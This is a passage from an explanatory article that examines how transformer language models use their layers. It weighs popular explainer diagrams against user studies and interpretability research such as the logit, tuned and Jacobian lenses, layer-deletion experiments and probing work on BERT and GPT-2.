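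An accurate caption for the collapsed boxes in GPT-style models would therefore say that the layers have the same structure but different weights, that the first few are hard to do without, and that the middle layers share a common format but do different things. Learners could also use a warning that these models can still work with a middle layer missing, at least outside mathematics, because the arrows between the boxes make every layer look essential.

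### What learners gain from Transformer Explainer

Cho and colleagues compared their tool, Transformer Explainer, with two of the other explainers, the blog post *The Illustrated GPT-2* and the 3Blue1Brown videos. They recruited people online who wanted to learn how text-generating AI works and rated their own familiarity with generative AI as low. After excluding 38 for inattention or too little use of the material, they had 90 participants, 30 for each explainer. They cut the blog post and the videos down to the relevant parts so that each explainer took about half an hour, and gave participants up to 45 minutes.

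A closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions followed. It asked:

- how a transformer generates text
- which diagram shows the structure of a text-generating transformer
- what tokens and embeddings are
- what queries, keys and values do
- why attention uses several heads
- why an MLP comes after attention
- how temperature and top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) affect the text

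The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. They did significantly better than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both), although the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for their own tool. The tool's users did better than blog readers on sampling and better than video viewers on the overall structure. They did relatively poorly on the MLP, the one topic for which the tool has no dedicated interactive element.

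The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored as low on the quiz as the blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand more than they can later demonstrate. This matters for the most popular explainers, though the evidence comes from one small group and a quiz taken immediately afterwards.

The gains look real but modest. Even the tool's users rated the clarity of the explanations only 3.07 out of 5. The tool's makers also ran the study, and two of the three instructors who helped set the learning objectives and review the questions are co-authors of the paper. More importantly for the collapsed boxes, no question covered whether different layers do different things, so a participant could score seven out of seven and still believe that all 12 of GPT-2's layers do the same thing. At least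 one participant asked whether attention heads specialise or agree with one another on key words.

### Showing a state at every layer

The main view of PatchLens, the tool with the Eiffel Tower example, is a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the token that the logit lens ranks first there, and clicking on a cell lists the top ten. Learners can see that the readings change from layer to layer, though they can't tell from a changed reading what a layer did. PatchLens also has to collapse layers, because only 8 to 12 columns fit on a screen. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, so the user folds some of them into bands.

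Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer on 61 people without formal AI training, 32 of whom used PatchLens. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers and what it takes as input in a new conversation. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more, so the result is inconclusive, though it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely.

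The researchers attribute this null result partly to the test. PatchLens teaches hardly any technical vocabulary beyond "token" and "next-token prediction", and a quiz written in one tool's vocabulary can't distinguish people who missed an idea from people who learned it in other words. They point to a question about giving the model examples, where all four answers mention the model's "weights", a word that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. The criticism of that question is fair, and the question accounts for about a quarter of the gap. But without it, Transformer Explainer still leads by 0.91 questions out of 12, and it stayed ahead in every variant of the analysis. Transformer Explainer users were also more interested in learning about AI from the start, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

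The groups differed much more in what they typed. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Almost all the prompts in the second group were the default sentence with words added, and nine people ran no prompt. Both tools accept any text, so Lincroft and colleagues conclude that exploration depends on whether a tool has shown learners what kinds of questions to ask. Their participants often reused the tutorial's patterns with new content. One tutorial prompt mentions telling the model a favourite colour "earlier", to show that the model can access only the current text, and one participant rewrote it to be about pets.

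I would be cautious about crediting the grid itself for this.

The PatchLens tutorial suggests in each unit that learners try a prompt of their own. The grid stays empty until someone enters a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded. In the earlier study, many of the tool's users named typing their own text as one of the most helpful features.

PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users (a median of 7 against 8 on a scale up to 10). About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. But 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with roughly a tenth of PatchLens users. Despite the lower demand, PatchLens users answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%), though they rated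 their own understanding marginally higher.

Some of these difficulties had already come up in a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students, held before PatchLens was designed. The students used the logit lens in a programming notebook that displayed the results as a conventional heatmap. Ten had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the plot to the residual stream. Several doubted that the method applied to their questions, because they had a chatbot in mind and the workshop used a base model, which only continues text. Some students became more confident in explaining how a model generates text, while others, mainly those who had been most confident beforehand, became less confident. One student with a computer science background felt they understood "a lot less" after seeing the readings. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop in confidence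 as a correction of overconfidence, since the same students were making competent observations. They propose teaching the architecture first and then letting learners intervene on the model, but neither study has tested this order.

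## The diagram in which each layer clarifies a word's meaning

The main diagram in Lee and Trott's article follows the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" through two layers. The first layer marks "wants" and "cash" as verbs, since both can also be nouns. The second marks "bank" as a financial institution rather than the side of a river, and "his" as referring to John. These clarifications appear in red parentheses. Lee and Trott leave out the later layers to keep the drawing manageable, but say that these develop a high-level understanding of the whole passage.

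Their warning that the model is "purely hypothetical" applies to which layer does which job, but not to the general order of the jobs. In the next paragraph, they say research suggests that the first few layers deal with syntax and ambiguities, and later layers with the passage as a whole.

The 3Blue1Brown overview doesn't assign a specific role to any layer. Sanderson and Sun describe vectors that "soak in context" as successive blocks change them, such as a vector for "king" that comes to represent a Scottish king. They say only that "the hope is" that the last vector will end up containing the essential meaning of the passage.

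Part of the diagram can't be right for a GPT-style model, because information moves only forward through the text. "Cash" is the strongest clue to the meaning of "bank", but it comes two words later, so the vector for "bank" can't include it. The model can combine the two words in the vector for "cash" or "the", which is enough to predict "check". A note beside "bank" would have to be based on weaker evidence, such as the fact that people rarely own a river bank.

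Also, the final vectors are used to predict the next word, rather than to describe the current one as the pictures suggest. The final vector for "bank" predicts that a word like "to" comes next, and the one for "king" predicts whatever follows "king". A rich description of the king may help with that prediction, but somewhere in the stack the layers have to turn the description into scores for other words.

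### Grammar before meaning

Evidence for the order that Lee and Trott describe goes back to BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once. Language software used to work as a pipeline in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same person. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence.

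They left BERT's weights unchanged and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe read a weighted mix of the states at all layers and learned the weights along with the task. The average layer number under these weights shows roughly where the probe found the most useful information. They also trained a series of probes for each task, starting with one that could read only the embeddings and giving each later one access to one more layer. The gain from layer l is then

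gain(l) = score with layers 0 to l − score with layers 0 to l−1

The "expected layer" at which the probe gets an example right is the average of the layer numbers from 1 upwards, weighted by these gains. It can be low even when some examples need a much later layer. If layer 1 added 6 points, layer 2 added 3 and layer 20 added 1, the expected layer would be (6×1 + 3×2 + 1×20)/10 = 3.2, although the hardest examples needed layer 20.

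On the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures showed the same order as the old pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version showed the same general order at about the same relative depths. In Lee and Trott's example, BERT would identify "cash" as a verb before linking "his" to John, as in their diagram.

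The paper also contains much of the evidence against taking this order too literally. In one set of test sentences, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before any attention step, so most words can be tagged without the later layers. Information about meaning was generally spread across the whole network, while information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers. For two of the tasks about meaning, the probes weighted all layers almost equally.

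Individual sentences also broke the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing that "he" smoked. Toronto's role in the sentence was supposed to be settled after its category, but it was settled first and apparently helped to correct the category. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the pipeline order holds on average but that single examples often depart from it. They add the usual caution about probes.

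The order may also partly reflect how much text each task needs. A word's part of speech usually depends on its neighbours, whereas a pronoun may refer to someone many words back. Coreference could therefore appear in later layers even if the model had no tendency to handle grammar before meaning. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examined intervening factors of this kind. Niu, Lu and Penn's *Does BERT rediscover a classical NLP pipeline?* (2022) rephrased the original paper's title as a question, and *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) lists the two papers together.

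BERT is also an imperfect substitute for GPT-3. Its vector for "bank" can include information from "cash" even when "cash" comes later in the sentence, which isn't possible in GPT-3. BERT also wasn't trained to turn each vector into a prediction of the next word. Researchers therefore had to test a GPT-style model to find out what its layers do.

### Missing layers and four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models in turn. In a separate test, they swapped each layer with its neighbour. The models typically kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

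The first layer was an exception in every model. Deleting or moving it made the model spread its probabilities thinly over many tokens, so Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding rather than a normal layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting the first layer seriously damaged predictions, while deleting any other layer had a barely perceptible effect.

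These results are hard to reconcile with a diagram in which layer two alone settles what "bank" means. If later layers depended on that one contribution, deleting it should do lasting damage to the prediction. Lad and colleagues suspect that several components push towards the same prediction, so the others can still produce it when one is removed. The layer-reordering experiments of Sun and colleagues also fit this explanation. But the figures are averages over ordinary text, in which many tokens are easy to predict, and a few ambiguous words could still depend heavily on a single layer.

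Lad and colleagues then looked at what layers at different depths do, in five model families with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join word pieces and names into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text in context | Probes for word meaning do best around the middle |
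| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress particular tokens take over; MLP outputs grow |

Feature engineering comes closest to Lee and Trott's diagram, and Lad and colleagues tested it with the same kind of ambiguity. They trained a probe at each layer to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, as "bank" does not in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The probe is a weak test, since its best accuracy was only a little over 60% on a yes-or-no question. It was also linear, and the later layers may hold the same information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Still, if each word's meaning got clearer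 all the way up, as in the diagram, we would expect the best scores at the top.

For the later stages, the researchers classified neurons by their output weights. Multiplying these weights by the unembedding shows which tokens a neuron would directly promote or suppress. Neurons that strongly promote a few tokens started to appear around the model's midpoint and became more common after it. In the last few layers, they were outnumbered by neurons that strongly suppress a few tokens.

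Lad and colleagues also took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice, in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on. When the block came from the second half of the model, the final prediction became more confident. Repeating layers at about 80–90% of the depth improved benchmark scores, which they attribute to clearer predictions.

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. Several stages may overlap within one layer, and individual tokens may take a different path from the average. In the version published at NeurIPS (2025), they call their account a hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues question one piece of the evidence, the gradual fall with depth in attention to the previous five tokens. They note that this could mean later layers gather context from further away, not that they stop gathering it.

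### Writing, erasing and adjusting

Csordás and colleagues addressed this with interventions on larger and newer models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B. The relative size of each layer's contribution drops around the middle of that model, as described above. They also measured the direction of the contribution. If F(l) is everything that a layer adds to the stream and h(l) is the stream it adds to, the cosine similarity is

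cos = F(l)·h(l) / (‖F(l)‖ ‖h(l)‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The researchers interpret a value near zero as writing something new, a negative value as erasing features and a positive value as strengthening them.

The first layer scored close to zero, which fits the idea that it brings in context from neighbouring tokens. The next layers scored mostly positive. The remaining layers in the first half tended to counteract what was already in the residual stream. Around the middle, the scores abruptly turned positive, and most layers in the second half strengthened what was there. The other Llama and Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

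A layer can help clarify a word's meaning by erasing information. To settle that "bank" means a financial institution, a layer may have to subtract the river sense as well as strengthen the financial one. Lee and Trott's diagram can't show this because its layers only add notes.

The measure is also cruder than the words "erase" and "strengthen" suggest. Suppose the stream is (4, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 3). The cosine similarity is about −0.32, so the layer counts as erasing, though most of its update is in a new direction. Csordás and colleagues note this limitation and warn that the interpretation may not fully apply to real models, where features overlap.

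Skipping layers gives firmer evidence. The researchers ran a prompt normally, ran it again without one layer, and compared what every later layer added in the two runs:

change(l) = ‖F(l) − F′(l)‖ / ‖F(l)‖

F′(l) is the contribution of layer l in the run with the gap. The measure is the largest change across all positions and prompts, so that a layer with an important but rare role still shows up.

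Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers did, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. The late layers still matter for the output, so they seem to adjust the prediction without relying much on one another's results.

The researchers then skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen token and measured the effects only at later positions. Apart from a few layers at the top, skipping a layer in the second half now had almost no effect. Some of this follows from the architecture, since layer 60's output at an earlier position can affect later positions only from layer 61 upwards, and the last layer's output can't affect them at all. But that limitation sets in gradually with depth, so it doesn't obviously explain a change around the midpoint.

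In Lee and Trott's example, the information that the final "the" position uses from the vectors for "John" and "bank" would mostly have to be in those vectors by about halfway up the stack of layers. This supports an important part of their diagram, which shows "bank" and "his" being clarified in low layers, where other positions can still use the results.

Csordás and colleagues also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the state at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from the state at each layer of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The larger model therefore seems to spread similar work over more layers, in smaller steps, instead of adding new kinds of work at the top. Among 132 open base models, deeper ones still scored better on benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for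 model width.

### Harder questions and extra depth

If layers resolved a text one step at a time, a question with more steps should keep more of them busy. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

depth = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l at earlier positions on the work done at later ones. They calculated the score for mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and for factual questions with increasing numbers of hops, using 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

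They also replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state, to see up to which layer the model needs information from that token. In an arithmetic example, the model needed all tokens until about the middle layers, and it did not need the tokens belonging to later steps at later layers. The results for a two-hop question were less clear. The researchers conclude that the models use a fixed amount of depth and don't solve subproblems in sequence.

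That conclusion goes further than the depth scores support. The scores give no evidence that a model uses more layers when a question has more steps. But a model could take two steps on every question within the same range of layers, and attribution graphs do show intermediate steps in some two-step answers.

Csordás and colleagues call their work a case study of Llama and Qwen models and say the findings may not hold for others. They don't explain how the models solve hard problems without using more depth, and they compare only one shallow model with one deep model. Most of the main experiments also used the ten mathematics problems mentioned earlier.

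One of their own models, Qwen 3 32B, also departed from the pattern. Its early layers seemed to gather information without building on each other's results from earlier positions, and integration across positions began only around layer 40. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use more depth. Fixed depth may therefore depend more on training than on the transformer design.

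*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, Microsoft Research, April 2026) revisits the question with a task that gives tighter control over difficulty. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The story ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply "daughter". Other stories chain up to ten relations. The answer is always a single token from a list of 14 family words, so the model has to work it out within the forward pass that predicts that token.

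Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position of each story. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it started to rise several layers earlier for easy stories.

They also changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and patched in states from the original. In longer stories, information about that word generally spread to other positions at earlier layers. It also tended to reach the last position earlier, but not in stories with more varied relations. The researchers call all this "some limited evidence" that pretrained models adapt their depth.

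The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and Pythia models for the task on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models, but the models lost their general language ability. When they made only small changes to the attention weights, the models kept that ability, and answers appeared at about the same depth for easy and hard stories. Patching showed that both kinds of retrained model used more layers to combine information from longer stories. The researchers suggest that a general-purpose model has fewer layers available for reasoning because it needs some for ordinary language processing, such as assembling words.

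The disagreement with Csordás and colleagues is smaller than it first looks. Their depth score averages over whole answers and measures how much skipping a layer disturbs later work, while the logit lens shows when one answer becomes readable. The models also differ, and the largest that Curth and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters. The two papers suggest that some models use somewhat more depth on harder problems, but neither found anything like one layer per step.

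The results on the family stories also don't fully fit the idea that the last layers simply sharpen the output. In almost all the models, the family words lost some of their probability in the final layers, and the predictions became less certain again. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but fell back to 10% at the end, where it often predicted a blank line to be filled in instead. Curth and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of the chat format used in the model's training. They suggest that final layers in general may also adjust how confident the prediction is.

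### How the diagram would have to change

In the lower half of the stack, vectors do take on context, and word meaning seems easiest to read around the middle. But several layers share the work, and some of it consists of removing what earlier layers wrote, so "each layer adds one cleaner meaning" is a fair description of that half only without "each" and "one". The model may also need more layers to settle the meaning of "bank" than the diagram suggests. Curth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun in which answers that depend on telling the two kinds of bank apart became readable about halfway through the network.

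The red notes in the upper half are mostly the wrong thing to draw. A better diagram would follow the vector for the final "the" and show candidates such as "check" becoming more or less likely, with little detail beside "John" and "bank". It would still be a simplification based on open models, since outside researchers can't run these tests on most commercial ones.

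## The running guess at each layer, from Poland to Warsaw

In one of their two examples from a real model, Lee and Trott do follow the vector at the final position. The model is a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and the prompt contains Paris as the capital of France, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. They report that for the first 15 layers, the model's top guess for the next token was a seemingly random word. At layers 16 to 19 it was "Poland", which they call "not correct, but getting warmer". From layer 20 on, it was "Warsaw".

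This is a traced finding, unlike the red notes about John and his bank. But all the words before the last layer come from a lens, not from the forward pass, so the wording wrongly suggests that GPT-2 itself produced one prediction at layer 16 and a better one at layer 20.

### The trace in the original paper

The example comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 Medium, and Lee and Trott report the sequence correctly. (The paper counts layers from 0, so its layer 19 is Lee and Trott's layer 20. The numbers here follow Lee and Trott.)

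Merullo and colleagues, however, describe "Poland" as the argument of a function rather than a near miss. In their account, the model first brings the country to the final position, and a later MLP then turns it into its capital.

A variant of the prompt fits their interpretation much better than "getting warmer". Without the French example, GPT-2 Medium answers in a full sentence, so the correct next token is "The". The lens ranks "The" first at layers 10 to 18, "Poland" at layers 19 to 23, and "The" again at layer 24. If these were successive guesses at the next word, the model would have had the right one at layer 10, dropped it at layer 19 and recovered it at the last layer. It makes more sense that information about Poland was building up in the vector while the next word was going to be "The" all along.

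The "Poland" stage also disappears when the prompt states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The lens readout then changes directly from a meaningless fragment to "Warsaw" at layer 17, presumably because attention can copy the answer from the prompt.

Merullo and colleagues looked for this pattern in six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Besides capitals, they tested capitalising colour words and putting verbs into the past tense. On average, across prompts that the models answered correctly, the argument generally rose in the lens ranking before the answer overtook it. This happened at similar relative depths in different models and was clearer in larger ones.

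The pattern didn't appear for every kind of fact. In three further tasks, where several inputs could share an answer (both Argentina and Spain lead to "Spanish"), the argument hardly rose, although GPT-2 Medium named a country's official language correctly 71% of the time. The model can evidently produce a fact about a country without passing through a stage in which the lens shows the country. The pattern also had exceptions among one-to-one tasks, and the results for noun plurals were mostly negative.

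The researchers also saved the vector that the MLP at layer 20 added in the Polish example and used it to replace the outputs of the MLPs in the top layers on nonsense prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue the pattern with "China", but with the saved vector its top prediction was "Beijing". This result, which Lee and Trott mention, is evidence that the vector does something like "replace a country with its capital".

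Inserting the vector worked less reliably than the single example suggests. Across all countries, the right capital ranked first 21.3% of the time, although its typical rank improved from about tenth to about third. The insertion had no real effect in roughly 37% of cases. Inserting the vector at only one layer raised the capital's rank, but not to first place, and the boost was about equal at any layer from 19 upwards. Merullo and colleagues therefore think that several MLPs push in much the same direction. Although "Warsaw" overtakes "Poland" at layer 20, other layers may have contributed to the change.

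Lee and Trott's claim that disabling a single MLP was enough to lose "Warsaw" needs more correction. The paper removed MLPs in growing blocks, from the top of the model down, and measured accuracy on whole datasets. Accuracy collapsed on questions the model had to answer from memory and fell much more slowly when the prompt contained the answer. On the colour task, for example, removing 24 of BLOOM's MLPs lowered accuracy by 17% when the model could copy the word unchanged and by 73%, to almost nothing, when it had to capitalise the word. So the upper MLPs matter as a group for this sort of answer, but the experiment can't show that the fact about Warsaw depends on one of them.

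### Two models with the same numbers

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. A model with only two words and two numbers per vector is enough to show what can go wrong. Its unembedding reads the first number as the score of "Warsaw" and the second as the score of "Poland". (Normalisation is left out.)

When the model is asked for the capital of Poland, its state halfway through the layers is (1, 3). The logit lens converts this state into an 88% probability for "Poland". The later layers add (2, −2), giving a final state of (3, 1), and the model outputs "Warsaw" with a probability of 88%.

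There are at least two ways to explain these numbers.

In the first case, the middle layers store the two entries in reverse order, and the later layers swap them on every prompt, whatever the question. The state (1, 3) already meant "Warsaw", but the logit lens decoded it in the wrong coordinates. In the second case, the coordinates are the same in every layer. The state (1, 3) meant "Poland", as the logit lens showed, and the model looked up the answer afterwards, when the later layers added (2, −2) because the answer had to be a capital.

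Both models go through identical states on this prompt, so (1, 3) can't distinguish them, but other prompts can. If the answer to a question is "Poland", the first model stores (3, 1) halfway up and then swaps the two numbers. Nothing requires the second model to make this swap.

### When the logit lens fails

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that GPT-2's readings moved fairly steadily towards its final output. In 2021 the same blogger found that the method extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models with a similar design. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method also failed on BLOOM and on OPT 125M, a small model. In more than half the layers of those two, the top word was often just the input token at that position.

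Some of the trouble comes from the lens leaving out everything the remaining layers would add. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the model may depend on it, and a state without it can decode to nonsense. The model's coordinates also drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, an early layer introduces two dimensions with very large variation. Even with those removed, states from layers farther apart are less alike.

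The tuned-lens paper measured the resulting bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and comparing it with the average in the model's real output. For most layers the gap was around 4 to 5 bits, which means the lens typically underrated the tokens the model favours by a factor of 16 to 32. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

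The logit lens on GPT-Neo always gives certain tokens too little probability. This makes it hard to read a trace as a guess that improves as evidence comes in, because a sensible forecaster's estimates shouldn't be off in a direction known in advance.

### The tuned lens and what it adds

The tuned lens corrects the state before reading it:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A, which can rotate or stretch the coordinates, and its own vector b, which can stand in for whatever the later layers usually add. The language model itself stays frozen. Training begins with A as the identity, so that the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens, and adjusts A and b over about 65 million tokens to minimise

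loss = average of Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the model's final probability for token t and q(t) is the lens's. The loss is zero when the two distributions match.

In the first two-word model, where the later layers always swap the entries, training would produce the matrix that swaps them back. The tuned lens would turn (1, 3) into (3, 1), giving the correct reading, "Warsaw". On real models, its readings had much less bias and were much closer to the final output than the logit lens's in all the families tested, up to 20 billion parameters. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did.

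If the training text contained mostly questions about capitals, the lens could learn b = (2, −2) and read "Warsaw" in the second two-word model as well, before the model had looked it up. Training rewards the lens for matching the final output, so the loss is the same whether A and b translate what the state contains or do some of the later layers' computation. The lens's designers chose the model's own output as the target, rather than the true next word, to discourage the lens from learning information the model lacks. That choice doesn't prevent the lens from reading a result before the model has computed it.

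A real tuned lens uses the same A and b for every prompt, so it can't learn a separate lookup for each question. The researchers also report that the directions that most influence the tuned lens tend to strongly influence the model's output, so the lens's readings don't come from irrelevant parts of the state. But a direction that stands for Poland would influence both the lens and the output whether the lens translated it as "Poland" or "Warsaw".

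### Are common words the model's first guesses?

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of running guesses in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which proposes that language models "guess, then refine". They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to record the top word at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B.

In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top words were among the ten most common tokens, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced around 80% of those early common words and almost all of the rare words it had started with. The other models showed similar patterns. Gupta and colleagues explain that the first layers have gathered little context, so the best strategy is to guess words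 that are common everywhere.

Another possible explanation is that the guess comes from the tuned lens rather than the model. Suppose a state contained no information about the next word. To minimise its loss, the lens would output the model's average prediction for every prompt. If "the" had an average probability of 5% and every other token had less, the lens would show "the" as the top guess every time, even though the model had made no guess.

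Gupta and colleagues offer several checks for bias. In one, they compared each token's average probability in the early-layer readings with its average in the final output. The two matched closely, so the tuned lens doesn't give common words too much probability overall. But the lens in the example above would also pass this test, since it outputs exactly the average. Looking only at the top-ranked word exaggerates the role of common tokens, because a token with a steady 5% can rank first on every prompt even when its average probability is correct.

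For a stronger check, they cut the influence of "the" on the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. If the lens favoured common words only because they dominate its training, "the" should have largely vanished from the early readings. It was still the second most frequent top word, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But they reduced the influence of only one token, and a lens that still learns to favour "a" and "of" might also raise "the" if their directions in the unembedding are similar.

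Gupta and colleagues also point out that common words dominate only the early readings, although every layer's lens is trained with the same kind of loss. But a lens that falls back on averages when a layer gives it little information would produce the same pattern. The plain logit lens doesn't settle the question either. It mostly shows rare tokens in the early layers, which they attribute to its failure to decode those layers, since nearly the whole vocabulary consists of rare tokens.

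Even with a trained correction, the first layer's state usually supports little more than a guess based on word frequency. This doesn't show whether any later layer receives "the" as a provisional prediction and has to revise it. Researchers could test that by removing the common-word directions from the early states and checking whether the later layers behave differently.

### Multiple-choice answers and early exit

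The same paper has better evidence about a later stage. Gupta and colleagues gave the models exam questions with options A to D, and sentences from film reviews to label "positive" or "negative". In the tuned lens, the valid options reached the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, then competed with one another. On the reviews, Pythia-6.9B's readings favoured "positive" on average until almost the last layer.

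To test this without a lens, the researchers took Pythia's state at the answer position while it was labelling a review and patched it into the same layer of a run on an exam question. Pythia still answered with one of the letters A to D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one.

So up to a certain depth, the remaining layers could still get the right kind of answer from the prompt. After that, the state at the answer position determined the kind of answer. In three of the four models, this switch came close to the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The exception was Llama3-8B, where the lens placed the switch too late because it also showed candidates such as "neutral", which wasn't an option. The patching supports two phases of processing, but it provides no evidence about the common words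 in the first layer or about which letter the model favoured at a given depth.

In the paper's other check, called early exit, Gupta and colleagues take the top word at an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there, and count how often it matches the final prediction. At layer 10, matches were almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They conclude that easy words need fewer layers. But the early exits also use the tuned lens, and a lens that shows "the" by default will match whenever the final prediction is "the".

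Their results for longer answers are harder to explain this way. When Pythia correctly produced a three-token answer (like "New York City"), the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. "York" isn't a common word, but it is easy to predict after "New". When the answer was wrong, later tokens still generally became the top prediction at earlier layers, but longer answers no longer needed more layers than single-token ones.

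### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, takes a different approach to the coordinate problem. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final state changes when one nudges each number in a middle state. The researchers calculate it for a thousand ordinary prompts and take the average:

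J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where t is the position of the nudge and t′ is that position or any later one. The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this one table:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l)·h))

If J(l) is the identity, this is the logit lens. The method doesn't train J(l) to match the model's answers. Because t′ includes later positions, a high-ranking word is one that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not necessarily as the next token.

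In the first of the two-word models, a small change to either entry becomes a change to the other, so the Jacobian swaps the entries and the lens outputs "Warsaw". In the second, the later layers add a fixed vector, which leaves a small change unaltered, so the Jacobian is the identity and the lens outputs "Poland".

| | Answer stored in other coordinates | Answer not yet looked up |
|---|---|---|
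| Logit lens | "Poland" (wrong) | "Poland" (right) |
| Tuned lens, trained on capital questions | "Warsaw" (right) | "Warsaw" (too early) |
| Jacobian lens | "Warsaw" (right) | "Poland" (right) |

In real models, sensitivities change from prompt to prompt, so the average will describe some prompts badly. But Gurnee and colleagues found the difference between the last two rows in practice. On prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output, and they consider it less useful than the plain logit lens for this purpose. The logit lens captured much of what the Jacobian lens did, but less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

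Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with key ones repeated on other Claude models. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, the lens showed recognisable concepts, many of which persisted over several positions. In the last few layers, it showed the next token instead.

One experiment shows both the middle and late stages. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange", neither the current token nor the next one. In the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. In another test, Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 first at around 71% of the depth, 42 about eight percentage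 points later, and 49 only in the last layers.

"Orange" is not a guess at the next word. The 21 is more like "Poland" in the GPT-2 trace, an intermediate value that the model needs to reach its answer.

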